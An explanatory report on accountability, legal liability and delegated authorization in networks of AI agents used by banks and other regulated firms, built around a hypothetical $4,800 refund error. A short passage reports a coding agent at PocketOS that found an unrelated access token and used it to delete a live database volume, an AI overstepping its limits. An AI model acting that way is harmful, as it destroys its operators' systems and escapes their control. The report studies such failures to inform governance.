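# Governance and compliance for networks of AI agents in regulated industries

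## What agent networks are and why responsibility is hard to trace

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan steps and act through software tools, with limited human direction. For example, a system that looks up a bank customer's transaction, compares it with the refund policy and issues the refund is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains the policy is not. An agent network is a group of agents that pass work to one another. Banks, insurers, hospitals and other regulated firms (businesses that need a licence or answer to a public supervisor) can build these networks from their own agents, agents that other companies run, or both.

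Mistakes in a network of agents are hard to trace. When an employee pays out the wrong sum, the firm can usually find the person, the instruction and the manager behind it. But several agents can handle the same job in a few seconds and produce a result that nobody approved, even if each agent stays within its own instructions.

### How one agent hands work to another

Many networks have an orchestrating agent, which splits a task into parts and assigns them to sub-agents. A sub-agent may pass on some of its work to other agents. A delegation chain is the sequence of handoffs from the person or firm that wanted the work done to the agent that did it. An agent's principal is the person or firm on whose behalf it acts.

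In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an engineer at Eon, a cloud data company, describes how one such network grew. Eon's assistant started as a single agent with many tools. It became a router, with a root agent that chooses a specialist, passes it the question and puts the reply together. About twenty specialists still run inside the same service, but three had to run outside it. One needed credentials for live systems that Eon did not want the assistant to hold, and another had to change on a different schedule. The third was an agent that a customer might build for itself, on software Eon does not run and with source code Eon will never see.

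Much like Eon with its customers' agents, a bank that relies on a vendor's agent can send requests and read answers but cannot see how the agent works internally.

### Two connection standards

Agents need a common format for reaching tools and each other, and two open standards now provide most of it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to a tool or a data source, such as a calendar, a customer database or a payment system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024, and the current version dates from July 28, 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*. MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level, according to the foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

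The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects one agent to another. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*. The protocol centers on the agent card, a structured description of what an agent can do and how to reach it. At Eon, a customer's administrator adds an agent by pasting in a web address and credentials. The assistant then fetches the card and can send the next question to the new agent. The orchestrating agent chooses among sub-agents partly by how their cards describe them. A firm can therefore add a sub-agent without writing code and, if its procedures are loose, without anyone in compliance knowing.

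It is less clear how many firms use A2A. *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) reports that more than 150 organizations back it and that it runs in production in financial services and other industries. But this is the project's own announcement, and backing a standard takes little commitment. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, found only 5 of 22 AI firms using it.

Eon's engineers use both standards and distinguish them by who decides what an answer means. A database connected through MCP returns rows, which the requesting agent has to interpret. An agent reached through A2A interprets the data itself and decides which tables to combine and how to define the requested quantity. This matters to a regulated firm because A2A moves part of the judgment to whoever runs the other agent.

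Eon also ran into two gaps in A2A. The protocol has no dedicated field for the identity of the person asking, so unless engineers add it themselves, the remote agent answers as if an anonymous service had called. Eon put the user's identity in a field meant for something else, which works because Eon controls both ends of the connection. A2A also carried too little information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it, so Eon had to write an extension. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists related work on agent identity and security for large companies among the MCP maintainers' priorities for coming releases.

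### How widely regulated firms use agents

The best current figures on agent use come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The Bank ran this survey, the fourth in a series, with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers and markets. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies responded, but only 105 completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

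Most of these agents may do rather little. The survey distinguished four levels of autonomy, and the shares overlap because a firm can run agents of several kinds:

| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a human decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except that certain actions need human approval | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

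Two percent of 105 is about two firms. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive jobs such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. Automated messages to customers were more common, at 16% of firms now and 34% including plans.

A small sample of firms reported these figures about themselves, and the Bank and the FCA present them as evidence about the participants, not a full assessment of the sector. The low autonomy figures fit what is known of some large institutions elsewhere. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on a Financial Times story.

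Other surveys give different numbers. CIO Dive cites a June report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. A survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found 52% of finance firms using agentic AI, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. Different samples probably explain part of the variation in adoption rates. The gap between 93% and 2% on autonomy seems to come from different definitions. An agent that issues refunds under a fixed limit is autonomous by a loose standard but falls well short of the top level in the UK survey. The UK figures are more useful here because they separate levels of autonomy, but they cover finance and don't cover hospitals.

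The survey's findings about suppliers matter as much for tracing responsibility as its findings about autonomy. Outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. 凤凰网 reports that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of these third-party systems and that 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances.

### A $480 refund that became $4,800

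Suppose a customer disputes a $480 card payment. The bank's service agent, which may approve refunds of up to $500, takes the case. It asks a vendor's agent to read the merchant's records and tells the bank's payments agent to pay. The vendor's agent returns the figure 4,800. The payments agent, which may pay up to $10,000, sends the customer $4,800.

| Agent | Who runs it | Limit | What it did |
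|---|---|---|---|
| Service agent | The bank | Refunds up to $500 | Took the dispute, requested the records, ordered the payment |
| Vendor's agent | The vendor | None relevant: it reads records | Returned 4,800 |
| Payments agent | The bank | Payments up to $10,000 | Sent $4,800 |

The customer now has $4,320 too much. The payments agent stayed well inside its own limit, and the service agent moved no money. Either the instruction to pay did not include the $500 limit, or the payments agent did not check it. The bank also can't tell from the $4,800 figure what went wrong at the vendor. It could be 480.0 with the decimal point lost, or the merchant's total for ten purchases of the same size. The bank may have only this figure, whereas it would also have the rows behind it if its own agent had read the records through MCP.

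A bank that let agents do this would be ahead of most of its peers, because few UK firms expect agents to initiate payments. But each step is ordinary, and together the steps raise the questions of who authorized the payment, who is accountable for it, and who must be told.

**Who authorized it?** The bank's logs, its systems' automatic records of each event, may well show that the service agent called the payments agent, but that doesn't establish that anyone allowed the service agent to order the $4,800 refund. A contributor to the technology publisher O'Reilly calls this the central weakness of current agent systems, and adds that when several agents share one account, their actions all look alike in the logs. The contributor is developing a protocol to fill the gap and so has an incentive to overstate it, but the argument holds for the refund. It also holds when no money moves, as in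 the article's example of an analyst's AI assistant that has access to customer transactions and asks a second agent to summarize them. The second agent is then working on customer records that nobody gave it permission to access.

The same article describes how a payment chain should work. A payer asks a bookkeeping agent for a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to make the transfer. Only the banking agent needs the power to move money, but it must be able to verify that the request came from an authorized bookkeeping agent. The refund shows that verifying the sender is not quite enough, because the payments agent could confirm that the order came from the bank's own service agent and still pay too much unless it could also check the amount against the service agent's approval limit.

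Two cryptographic tools help establish what passed between the agents. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a message or file, and it no longer matches if even one character changes. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and that others can check with a matching public key. Access tokens, the signed credentials that state what an agent may do, rely on signatures. Audit trails, the protected records from which an outsider can reconstruct events, can use both tools. Neither tool shows whether a figure is correct. A signed reply from the vendor's agent would prove that it had sent 4,800, but the merchant's records might still show 480.

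Accountability, liability and responsibility are easy to confuse, but they can fall on different parties. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for an action to someone who can impose consequences, as a bank must to its supervisor. Liability is the legal duty to pay for or repair harm. Responsibility is a looser term that covers both having a job to do and having caused a result. The vendor's engineers may be responsible for the misread figure while the bank remains accountable to its supervisor for the payment, and the contract between the two companies may determine who bears the $4,320.

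It is also hard to find where anyone decided on $4,800. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates a recommendation from a decision, and a decision from its execution, and calls for a record entry for every handoff between agents. In the refund, the vendor's agent supplied a number and the payments agent made the transfer. The service agent decided that the customer should get a refund. Whether it also decided the amount depends on whether it saw that number before the payments agent sent the money, and without a record of that handoff the bank may be unable to tell.

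The law firm Burges Salmon reports in *An eye on AI in financial services* that a global survey found unresolved friction between financial firms and their vendors over accountability, even though the established regulatory standard holds the financial firm both accountable and liable.

The bank must tell the customer about the error, since it will want its money back. Whom else it must tell depends on what happened. A misread decimal point is a processing error, but if someone had tampered with the merchant's records, the same $4,800 error would be a security incident, and the bank might have to report it to different authorities. The bank therefore has to trace the failure, at least roughly, before it can know whom else to notify.

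The bank's obligations also depend on whether it is reading binding rules or supervisory guidance. Binding rules are laws, and regulations made under them, that an authority can enforce directly. Supervisory guidance states what a regulator expects. It isn't binding law, but a firm that ignores it may find it harder to show that it kept the rules. The UK has both. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters that the regulator would apply existing rules to agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). She named the senior managers regime, which the FCA uses to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing, and the consumer duty, which requires firms to put customers' interests first. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in late November, sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media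 platforms. The vendor in the refund case also has reason to read it, because technology companies whose agents arrange borrowing or facilitate payments could themselves come under financial regulation, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026).

British officials differ somewhat on whether the existing rules are enough. The FCA's *The Mills Review* warns against rushing to write new ones and favors building on the regulator's current approach, which judges firms by the outcomes they produce. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, sounds less sure. In a speech reported by Banking Exchange, she said that the frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated ones may be needed. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a human to oversee every action an agent takes. A clerk who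 checked each refund would probably have caught the $4,800, but checking them all would leave the bank little reason to use agents.

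## Who answers in law when one agent hands work to another

Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* points out that an AI agent cannot pay damages or appear in court. Nobody can sue it, so a court has to attribute its acts to a person or a company. For the $4,800 refund, the candidates are the bank, the vendor whose agent read the merchant's records, and the developer of the AI model inside the vendor's agent. The main legal grounds for a claim against them are agency law, negligence, contract and product liability. Judges and lawmakers established the basics of all four long before software could delegate work.

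### What courts have decided so far

An early ruling came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had booked a flight after his grandmother's death, relying on incorrect fare information from Air Canada's chatbot. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, which it described as "a remarkable submission" (Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). It awarded Moffatt $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

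People cite *Moffatt* for more than it supports. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analyzes the problem rather superficially. The case involved one chatbot on one company's website, with no handoff between agents.

Later rulings come from more senior courts. In June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for AI search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*) and rejected the defense that users can check the summaries themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

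In a Chinese case with the opposite outcome, an AI assistant invented a university campus, insisted it existed, and promised the user ¥100,000 if the answer proved wrong. The user sued, but the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and the judgment is final, according to Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*. The court reasoned that an AI cannot make binding promises of its own and that the developer had not authorized this one to speak for the company, Sixth Tone reports.

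The Canadian and Chinese results can be reconciled because the two chatbots served different purposes. Air Canada put its chatbot on its site to answer questions about its own fares. The Chinese developer offered a general assistant, and users had little reason to think it could commit the company to a payment. A bank's service agent, which customers use to ask about their accounts, is much closer to Air Canada's chatbot.

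The most important American decision is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, from August 4, 2026. Perplexity's browser includes an assistant that shops for the user. It sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step, but only the browser on the user's machine communicates with Amazon. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the user accesses Amazon's computers and Perplexity does not. The assistant could not be the one accessing them because the statute covers access by persons, and the assistant is a tool. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) stresses that the court confined its holding to "access" under anti-hacking law and left open tort claims, which cover civil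 wrongs such as negligence.

Bristows' *Agentic AI* finds it hard to accept that the court ascribed the assistant's actions wholly to the user, when the assistant could not have navigated Amazon without Perplexity's instructions. ZwillGen, another law firm, quotes the judges' remark that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what AI agents do. None of these rulings deals with one company's agent passing work to another's.

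### Agency law

Agency law governs what happens when one party acts for another. American lawyers usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it but do not have to. The Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Software is not a person and cannot consent, so lawyers who apply these rules to AI agents do so by analogy.

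Section 3.15 seems written for delegation chains. A subagent, in the legal sense, is a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent had agreed to do for the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. An agent may appoint a subagent only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so. It has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to appoint one. It has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes it has that authority because of something the principal said or did.

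In the refund case, this rule applies between the companies, because the service agent can't be legally responsible for anything. Suppose the bank hires the vendor to investigate disputes on its behalf, and the vendor's agent passes the reading of merchant records to a third company's agent. The third company could then be the vendor's subagent, in which case the vendor would have to answer to the bank for the figure of 4,800. The bank runs both the service agent and the payments agent, so what passed between them is internal to the bank, and the bank itself made the $4,800 payment.

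The argument against the vendor can fail for two reasons. First, the vendor may not be the bank's agent. A company that sells record lookups to fifty banks and decides for itself how to do them looks more like an independent supplier, and if it is one, section 3.15 doesn't apply. Second, the vendor may not have had permission to appoint a subagent. Kolt (2025) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that an agent may usually do so only when it reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. If software picks the third company while the job is running, the bank may never have said anything that implies consent. A bank can avoid a dispute over consent by listing in the contract which companies' agents the vendor may use.

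Apparent authority matters more for customers, who do not know an agent's limits. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the doctrine to customer-service chatbots. It treats the scripts and protocols the business gave the program as actual authority, and bases apparent authority on what the business led customers to believe. If the bank's agent had promised a $700 refund on a $700 dispute, the bank might have to honor it despite the $500 limit. A customer who disputed $480 and received $4,800 has a much weaker case for keeping it.

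Agency law can also make a vendor directly liable to outsiders. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against a supplier of hiring software on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The theory relied on employment statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, so it may not apply to a bank's vendor.

#### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

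Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has made one of the fullest attempts to apply agency law to AI agents. His article examines what designers and regulators can learn from agency law, not whether a court could apply it directly. He finds that agency law describes the problems well. An agent often knows more than its principal, so the law requires the agent to report facts the principal would want to know. Instructions are always incomplete, so the agent must interpret them reasonably and sometimes ask the principal. The agent must also be loyal and may delegate only within limits.

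The description fits the refund well. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that people with delegated power can do more with it than they are permitted to do. The payments agent could send $10,000, but it had that power to pay refunds the bank owed. A human clerk who noticed a payment ten times the disputed amount would have had a duty to speak up.

The usual means of keeping human agents in line don't transfer to AI agents. An AI agent has no natural interest in money, so commissions and profit shares don't motivate it, and fines and prison don't deter it. Its failures also often come from a lack of competence, which a bonus wouldn't fix. Monitoring is difficult when agents act faster than people can follow, and an AI agent assigned to watch the others can fail in the same ways they do. Designers could build agents that value their own funds, but those agents would then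 have the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to prevent.

Loyalty fits AI agents less well than Kolt's description suggests when several companies are involved. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that model trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an agent does, whereas the law assumes one principal and one agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) adds that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to the outsiders an agent deals with. In the refund example, at least two companies other than the bank were behind the vendor's agent.

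### Negligence in choosing, configuring and supervising

A negligence claim avoids the problem of personhood because it concerns what people did before and around the agent's act. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm that the law compensates. Kolt explains that under the Restatement, a principal is liable for harm caused by its own carelessness in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent.

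*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) divides this duty into selection and supervision. When a person chooses the first agent carelessly, the claim is negligent selection. If that agent then chooses another agent badly, the claim is more likely to be negligent supervision by the person or firm at the top. A bank could not escape liability by showing that it had vetted its orchestrating agent and that the agent had picked the bad sub-agent. Riskier tasks require more supervision. In Gabison and Xian's example, an agent that designs a public library and orders the materials needs more than one that books a holiday.

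In the refund example, the bank was obviously careless in how it configured the agents. It let an agent with a $500 limit give orders to one with a $10,000 limit, and nothing compared the payment with the amount in dispute, a check that would have cost the bank almost nothing. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a real case that raises the same issue. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. A court considering negligence would ask who had left such a powerful token within the agent's reach.

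The vendor may have been careless too. Suppose the customer has spent the $4,320, the bank cannot get any of it back, and the bank sues the vendor for negligence. Many American states reduce damages by the claimant's share of the fault. If a court put 60% of the fault on the bank and 40% on the vendor, the vendor would owe $1,728. In states that bar recovery when the claimant is more at fault than the defendant, the bank would get nothing. The claim might fail before a court divides the fault, because courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, especially between companies that could have settled the matter by contract.

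Foreseeability is another obstacle, because a defendant is normally liable in negligence only for harm it could have foreseen. Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behavior is hard to predict. The limit might also reward the firm that tested least. This doubt hardly matters for the refund, since a misplaced decimal point is among the most foreseeable errors in banking. Proving that a particular agent failed is a separate problem that depends mainly on the records.

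### Contract terms

The contract between the bank and the vendor can set an accuracy standard, require the vendor to cover the bank's losses (an indemnity), or exclude liability. Gabison and Xian favor settling liability by contract in principle. A provider may refuse open-ended liability because it cannot predict how customers will deploy its agents. The two sides can divide the risk once legislators and courts have made clear what happens without a contract.

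In practice, contract terms tend to favor the supplier. Bristows warns that customers may have very little recourse if a supplier's agent goes wrong. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026), a post on a consultant's blog, cites an insurance industry report as saying that standard vendor contracts cap damages at twelve months of fees. This account is secondhand, but such caps are common in software contracts.

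A cap like that would cover one bad refund, but an agent can repeat a mistake quickly. If the same fault overpaid 1,000 customers by $4,320 each, the bank would lose $4.32 million before any repayments. A bank that paid the vendor $200,000 a year could recover no more than that from it.

Contracts also bind only the parties to them. The bank has no contract with the developer of the vendor's AI model, so it must claim against the vendor, which may then claim against the developer under a separate contract with its own liability cap. The customer is not a party to either contract, so a term that makes the vendor responsible for errors does not let the bank send an underpaid customer to the vendor.

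### Product liability

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. In the US, according to Gabison and Xian, the defect can be in how a particular item was made, in the design, or in the warnings, though courts assessing a design often ask whether a safer one was feasible. Whether software counts as a product or a service depends on the facts of each case, and they think more autonomous agents look more like services, which are usually judged under negligence. The Hangzhou court took the same view of AI-generated content, according to CADE's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*.

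The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, as *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined* notes. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and the new rules cover products placed on the market after that date. They also ease the claimant's burden of proof. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect, or the causal link to the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer may rebut these presumptions.

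The directive does not help with the refund, because it compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial loss, and the bank is not an individual. It would matter far more in a hospital, where a patient harmed because a sub-agent misread a dose of 4.8 milligrams as 48 could claim against the manufacturer without proving carelessness.

The directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component was integrated into the product, or connected to it, within the control of the product's manufacturer. That covers a supplier whose agent the manufacturer chose, but it is much less clear that it covers the supplier of an agent that the orchestrating agent found through an agent card and called for the first time.

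### Harm with more than one cause

Gabison and Xian give the most developed account of what happens when several agents contribute to the same harm. In one of their hypothetical cases, a man hires a delivery company to send a birthday cake from New York to Salt Lake City. Without human involvement, the company's agents arrange a flight with one firm and a drone with another, and the drone drops the package on a passerby. She sues the customer and all three companies.

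A court could divide a victim's damages according to each party's contribution, but Gabison and Xian expect courts to avoid this where they can, because the shares are hard to estimate. When courts cannot separate the causes, they tend to impose joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the full amount from any one defendant. That defendant then has to seek contributions from the rest. Courts could go further and infer carelessness from the accident itself, or treat agent networks as a risky activity that carries strict liability. These predictions rest on general American legal principles and on systems of up to a few dozen agents.

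The wrong refund has two causes, and no expert could rank them by looking at the code. The bank would have paid the right sum if the vendor's agent had returned 480, and the payments agent would have blocked the wrong sum if it had checked the service agent's limit. Leaving card-network rules aside, if the bank had charged the whole $4,800 back to the merchant and the court allowed a claim for financial loss, joint and several liability would let the merchant recover the $4,320 excess from either the bank or the vendor. The two companies could then argue over their shares.

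### Why reimbursement does not end the bank's duties

Even an uncapped indemnity only transfers money. When it applied for its license, the bank alone took on the duties to treat customers properly, keep records and control its risks. The supervisor can inspect the bank, fine it or restrict its business, but often has little or no direct power over the vendor. If a bank could transfer its duties along with the work, it could put its riskiest operations out of the supervisor's reach by hiring someone else to run them.

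Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a financial firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible at all times for meeting its legal obligations.

The same logic applied to lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case that Gabison and Xian analyze. Two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and then stood by them. The judge punished the lawyers and their firm. OpenAI bore no responsibility, because it was the lawyers who owed the court accurate information. A bank is in much the same position when it tells its supervisor that the vendor's agent got the figure wrong.

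### One firm or several?

Some commentators would put all the liability on the firm that deploys the agents. According to Heaton, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that an AI agent is the agent of whoever deploys it, and that the law should treat it that way. This would help an injured customer, who would have only one defendant to sue, would already know its name, and could usually expect it to be able to pay. The firm also chose to use the agents and profits from them.

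The problem with holding the deploying firm liable is that it often can't fix the fault. A bank can add checks around a vendor's agent but cannot correct the agent itself. Gabison and Xian similarly object that holding only the orchestrating agent's side liable gives the companies behind the sub-agents no reason to improve them. Supporters of deployer liability can reply that the bank will push vendors to improve by demanding indemnities and dropping those that make mistakes. That works for a large bank with several vendors to choose from, but it is less convincing for a small insurer that buys on standard terms.

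The alternative is to divide liability according to who controls each step. The vendor would be liable for the misread figure, and the bank for the missing check. This makes whoever could have prevented the error pay for it, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that if liability depends on the control a firm exercises, operators can escape it by failing to control their software. The Perplexity ruling suggests how a firm might do so deliberately. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their tools visit.

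To decide who is liable, Kolt would consider who had the information and technical means to prevent the harm, and who has the resources to repair it. Under that test, the bank cannot defend itself by saying it left the payments agent alone, because it could have added the check at any time.

Dividing liability also requires evidence of what each agent did. ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit vacates Amazon injunction; AI agent logs emerge as eDiscovery issue* notes that these records can be split between the user's device, the user's account and the AI provider's systems. A bank can at least demand logs in its contracts, but a customer can't, and should not have to work out which of the companies involved made the error before getting any money back.

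Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in June 2026, raises a more basic objection that applies to both positions. She argues that current proposals assume a single agent, with a known developer and a person who authorized it to act. Her example is California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, which bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But if one company's agent calls a second company's agent, which calls a third's, the statute does not settle how the three companies should share liability. No human chose the combination of agents, and the company that deployed the first may not know that the third was involved.

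For regulated firms, this objection is weaker against the first position than against the second. However many agents join the chain, the customer has an account with one licensed bank, so nobody has to trace the handoffs to identify the firm that must pay the customer first. Srinivasan's argument is much stronger when the vendor and any companies further down the chain have to settle their shares of the liability, because she says most networks keep no usable record of each handoff.

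It would therefore be better for the bank to compensate customers in full and then recover from each company according to what that company could have prevented. Contract caps would still limit what the bank could recover, and legislators would have to decide whether to restrict them. Srinivasan would require a log of every handoff and a verifiable identity for every agent. She also offers legislators three ways to allocate liability: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the orchestrating agent's developer is primarily responsible unless it can show otherwise. If the bank built its own service agent, the presumption would make the bank responsible for the refund, and the bank could shift part of the loss only by proving what the vendor's agent had sent.

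## How agents prove who they are and pass on limited authority

A bank that wants a vendor to bear part of a loss must show which agent did what, and with whose permission. It can't show this if its agents work under an employee's login. If an employee gives an agent her password, or runs it inside her own account on her laptop, every system the agent reaches records her name. When the agent changes a customer's address, for example, the log lists her as the person who changed it.

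Sharing logins with agents has quickly become common, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The post highlights financial transactions and health records, where firms need non-repudiation, meaning proof strong enough that nobody can credibly deny having carried out a transaction. An employee who shares her login with an agent can credibly deny a transaction made under it, because the agent may have carried it out.

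Firms also give agents API keys, which are fixed secret strings that give access to a service. An agent using a key doesn't act under an employee's name, but anyone who obtains the key can use it, usually to reach the whole service. Developers often leave keys and tokens in configuration files and logs.

NIST's remedy is to give every agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. Software companies broadly agree. In filings to NIST summarized by the Technology Policy Institute (2026), Okta, Twilio and others asked for agents to have their own identities and for ways to revoke an agent's access at machine speed. Okta stands to gain because it sells identity software, but it is hard to see how a bank could trace a refund without some form of agent identity.

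### From a person's login to a sub-agent's token

Most delegated access builds on OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens where users approve an app's request to read their calendar. The app then gets an access token instead of the user's password. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that access is handed off only once, from one app to one service. A firm that applies OAuth to agents unchanged ends up either letting the agent reuse the person's own token or falling back on fixed keys with broad access.

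In 2020, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published an extension that adds further handoffs. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. An agent that impersonates a person gets her rights, and the service it contacts can't tell the agent from the person. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both of them. The standard permits either, so a bank can adopt token exchange and still have the borrowed-login problem.

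In the refund case, the authority to pay comes from the bank. The person named in the token should therefore be someone like the bank's refunds manager, and not the customer who asked for the money. Delegated access would then work like this:

1. The manager logs in to the bank's authorization server, the system that issues tokens. This is authentication, which establishes who she is.
2. The server issues the service agent a token that names the manager and the agent and permits refunds of up to $500. This is authorization, which establishes what the agent may do.
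3. The service agent wants the payments agent to send the money. It sends the server its own token and one that identifies the payments agent, and asks for a new token for this job.
4. The server checks both tokens against the bank's policy and issues a narrower one, perhaps valid for a minute.
5. The payments agent presents the new token to the payment system, which checks the signature, the expiry time and the permitted action before it moves any money.

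Simplified, the contents of the last token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://tokens.bank.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "exp": 1796472060,
  "sub": "refunds-manager",
  "scope": "refund",
  "max_amount_usd": 500,
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "service-agent" }
  }
}
```

The top three lines give the server that issued the token, the system that should accept it, and the time it expires. The outer "sub" is the person whose authority the agents are using. The "act" field, short for actor, names the agent now acting for her, and a second "act" inside it names the previous agent. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest agent innermost.

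Jones and colleagues say that a system deciding whether to allow an action must consider only the main body of the token and the current actor, and must treat the earlier actors in this history as information only. So the payment system must not read "service-agent" in the inner layer, then look up and apply that agent's $500 limit. The limit has to be in the main body, which is why the example has a field for it.

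RFC 8693 doesn't define that field. An ordinary OAuth scope is a word such as "refund", with no amount attached. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for more detailed permissions, and to Transaction Tokens, which would carry the details of a request along a chain of calls but whose specification is still in development.

All of this is easier inside one bank, where a single server can issue every token. *AI Identity* finds no production-ready standard that lets every service trace authority back to the original person when the chain runs through a vendor and then the vendor's supplier.

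### The subset rule and the $4,800 refund

Let A1 be the set of actions that the service agent may take, and A2 the set that it passes to the payments agent. Narrowed authority requires

A2 ⊆ A1

For this refund, the payments agent may do only what the service agent itself could have authorized. If the payments agent passes work to a third agent, the same limit applies, so A3 ⊆ A2 ⊆ A1, and no later agent in the chain can have more authority than the first.

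A1 contains a refund of $480 but not one of $4,800. The payments agent has its own limit of $10,000, but the token's $500 cap applies to this job because it is lower. When the vendor's agent returns 4,800, the payments agent's software compares the amount with the cap and rejects the payment. The payment system should repeat the check in case the agent skips it. Neither check requires knowing whether the vendor misplaced a decimal point.

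It would be even better to cap the token at the disputed $480, name the customer's account and make the token valid for one payment. A $500 cap alone would let the bank overpay by $20 if the vendor's agent returned 500 instead of 480, and it would also allow ten payments of $480.

Token exchange does not enforce the subset rule by itself. Jones and colleagues say that a new token might be narrower than the old one, but leave that to the server's policy. Revocation has a similar gap because the new token has no lasting link to the one it came from. If the manager cancels the service agent's authority at noon, a token already issued to the payments agent may keep working until it expires, unless the bank has built a way to cancel it too. The payments agent could go on paying for up to a minute with a one-minute token, or up to a day with a one-day token.

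### A design in which the person signs

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version with three tokens. The first identifies the person, much as an ordinary login does. The second identifies the agent and can describe what it can do. The third is a delegation token that the person signs. It contains references to the other two, such as their hashes, along with the agent's permissions, an expiry time or an address for checking revocation, and possibly an address for logs. A service that trusts the identity provider (the system that vouches for the person and the agent) can verify all three tokens.

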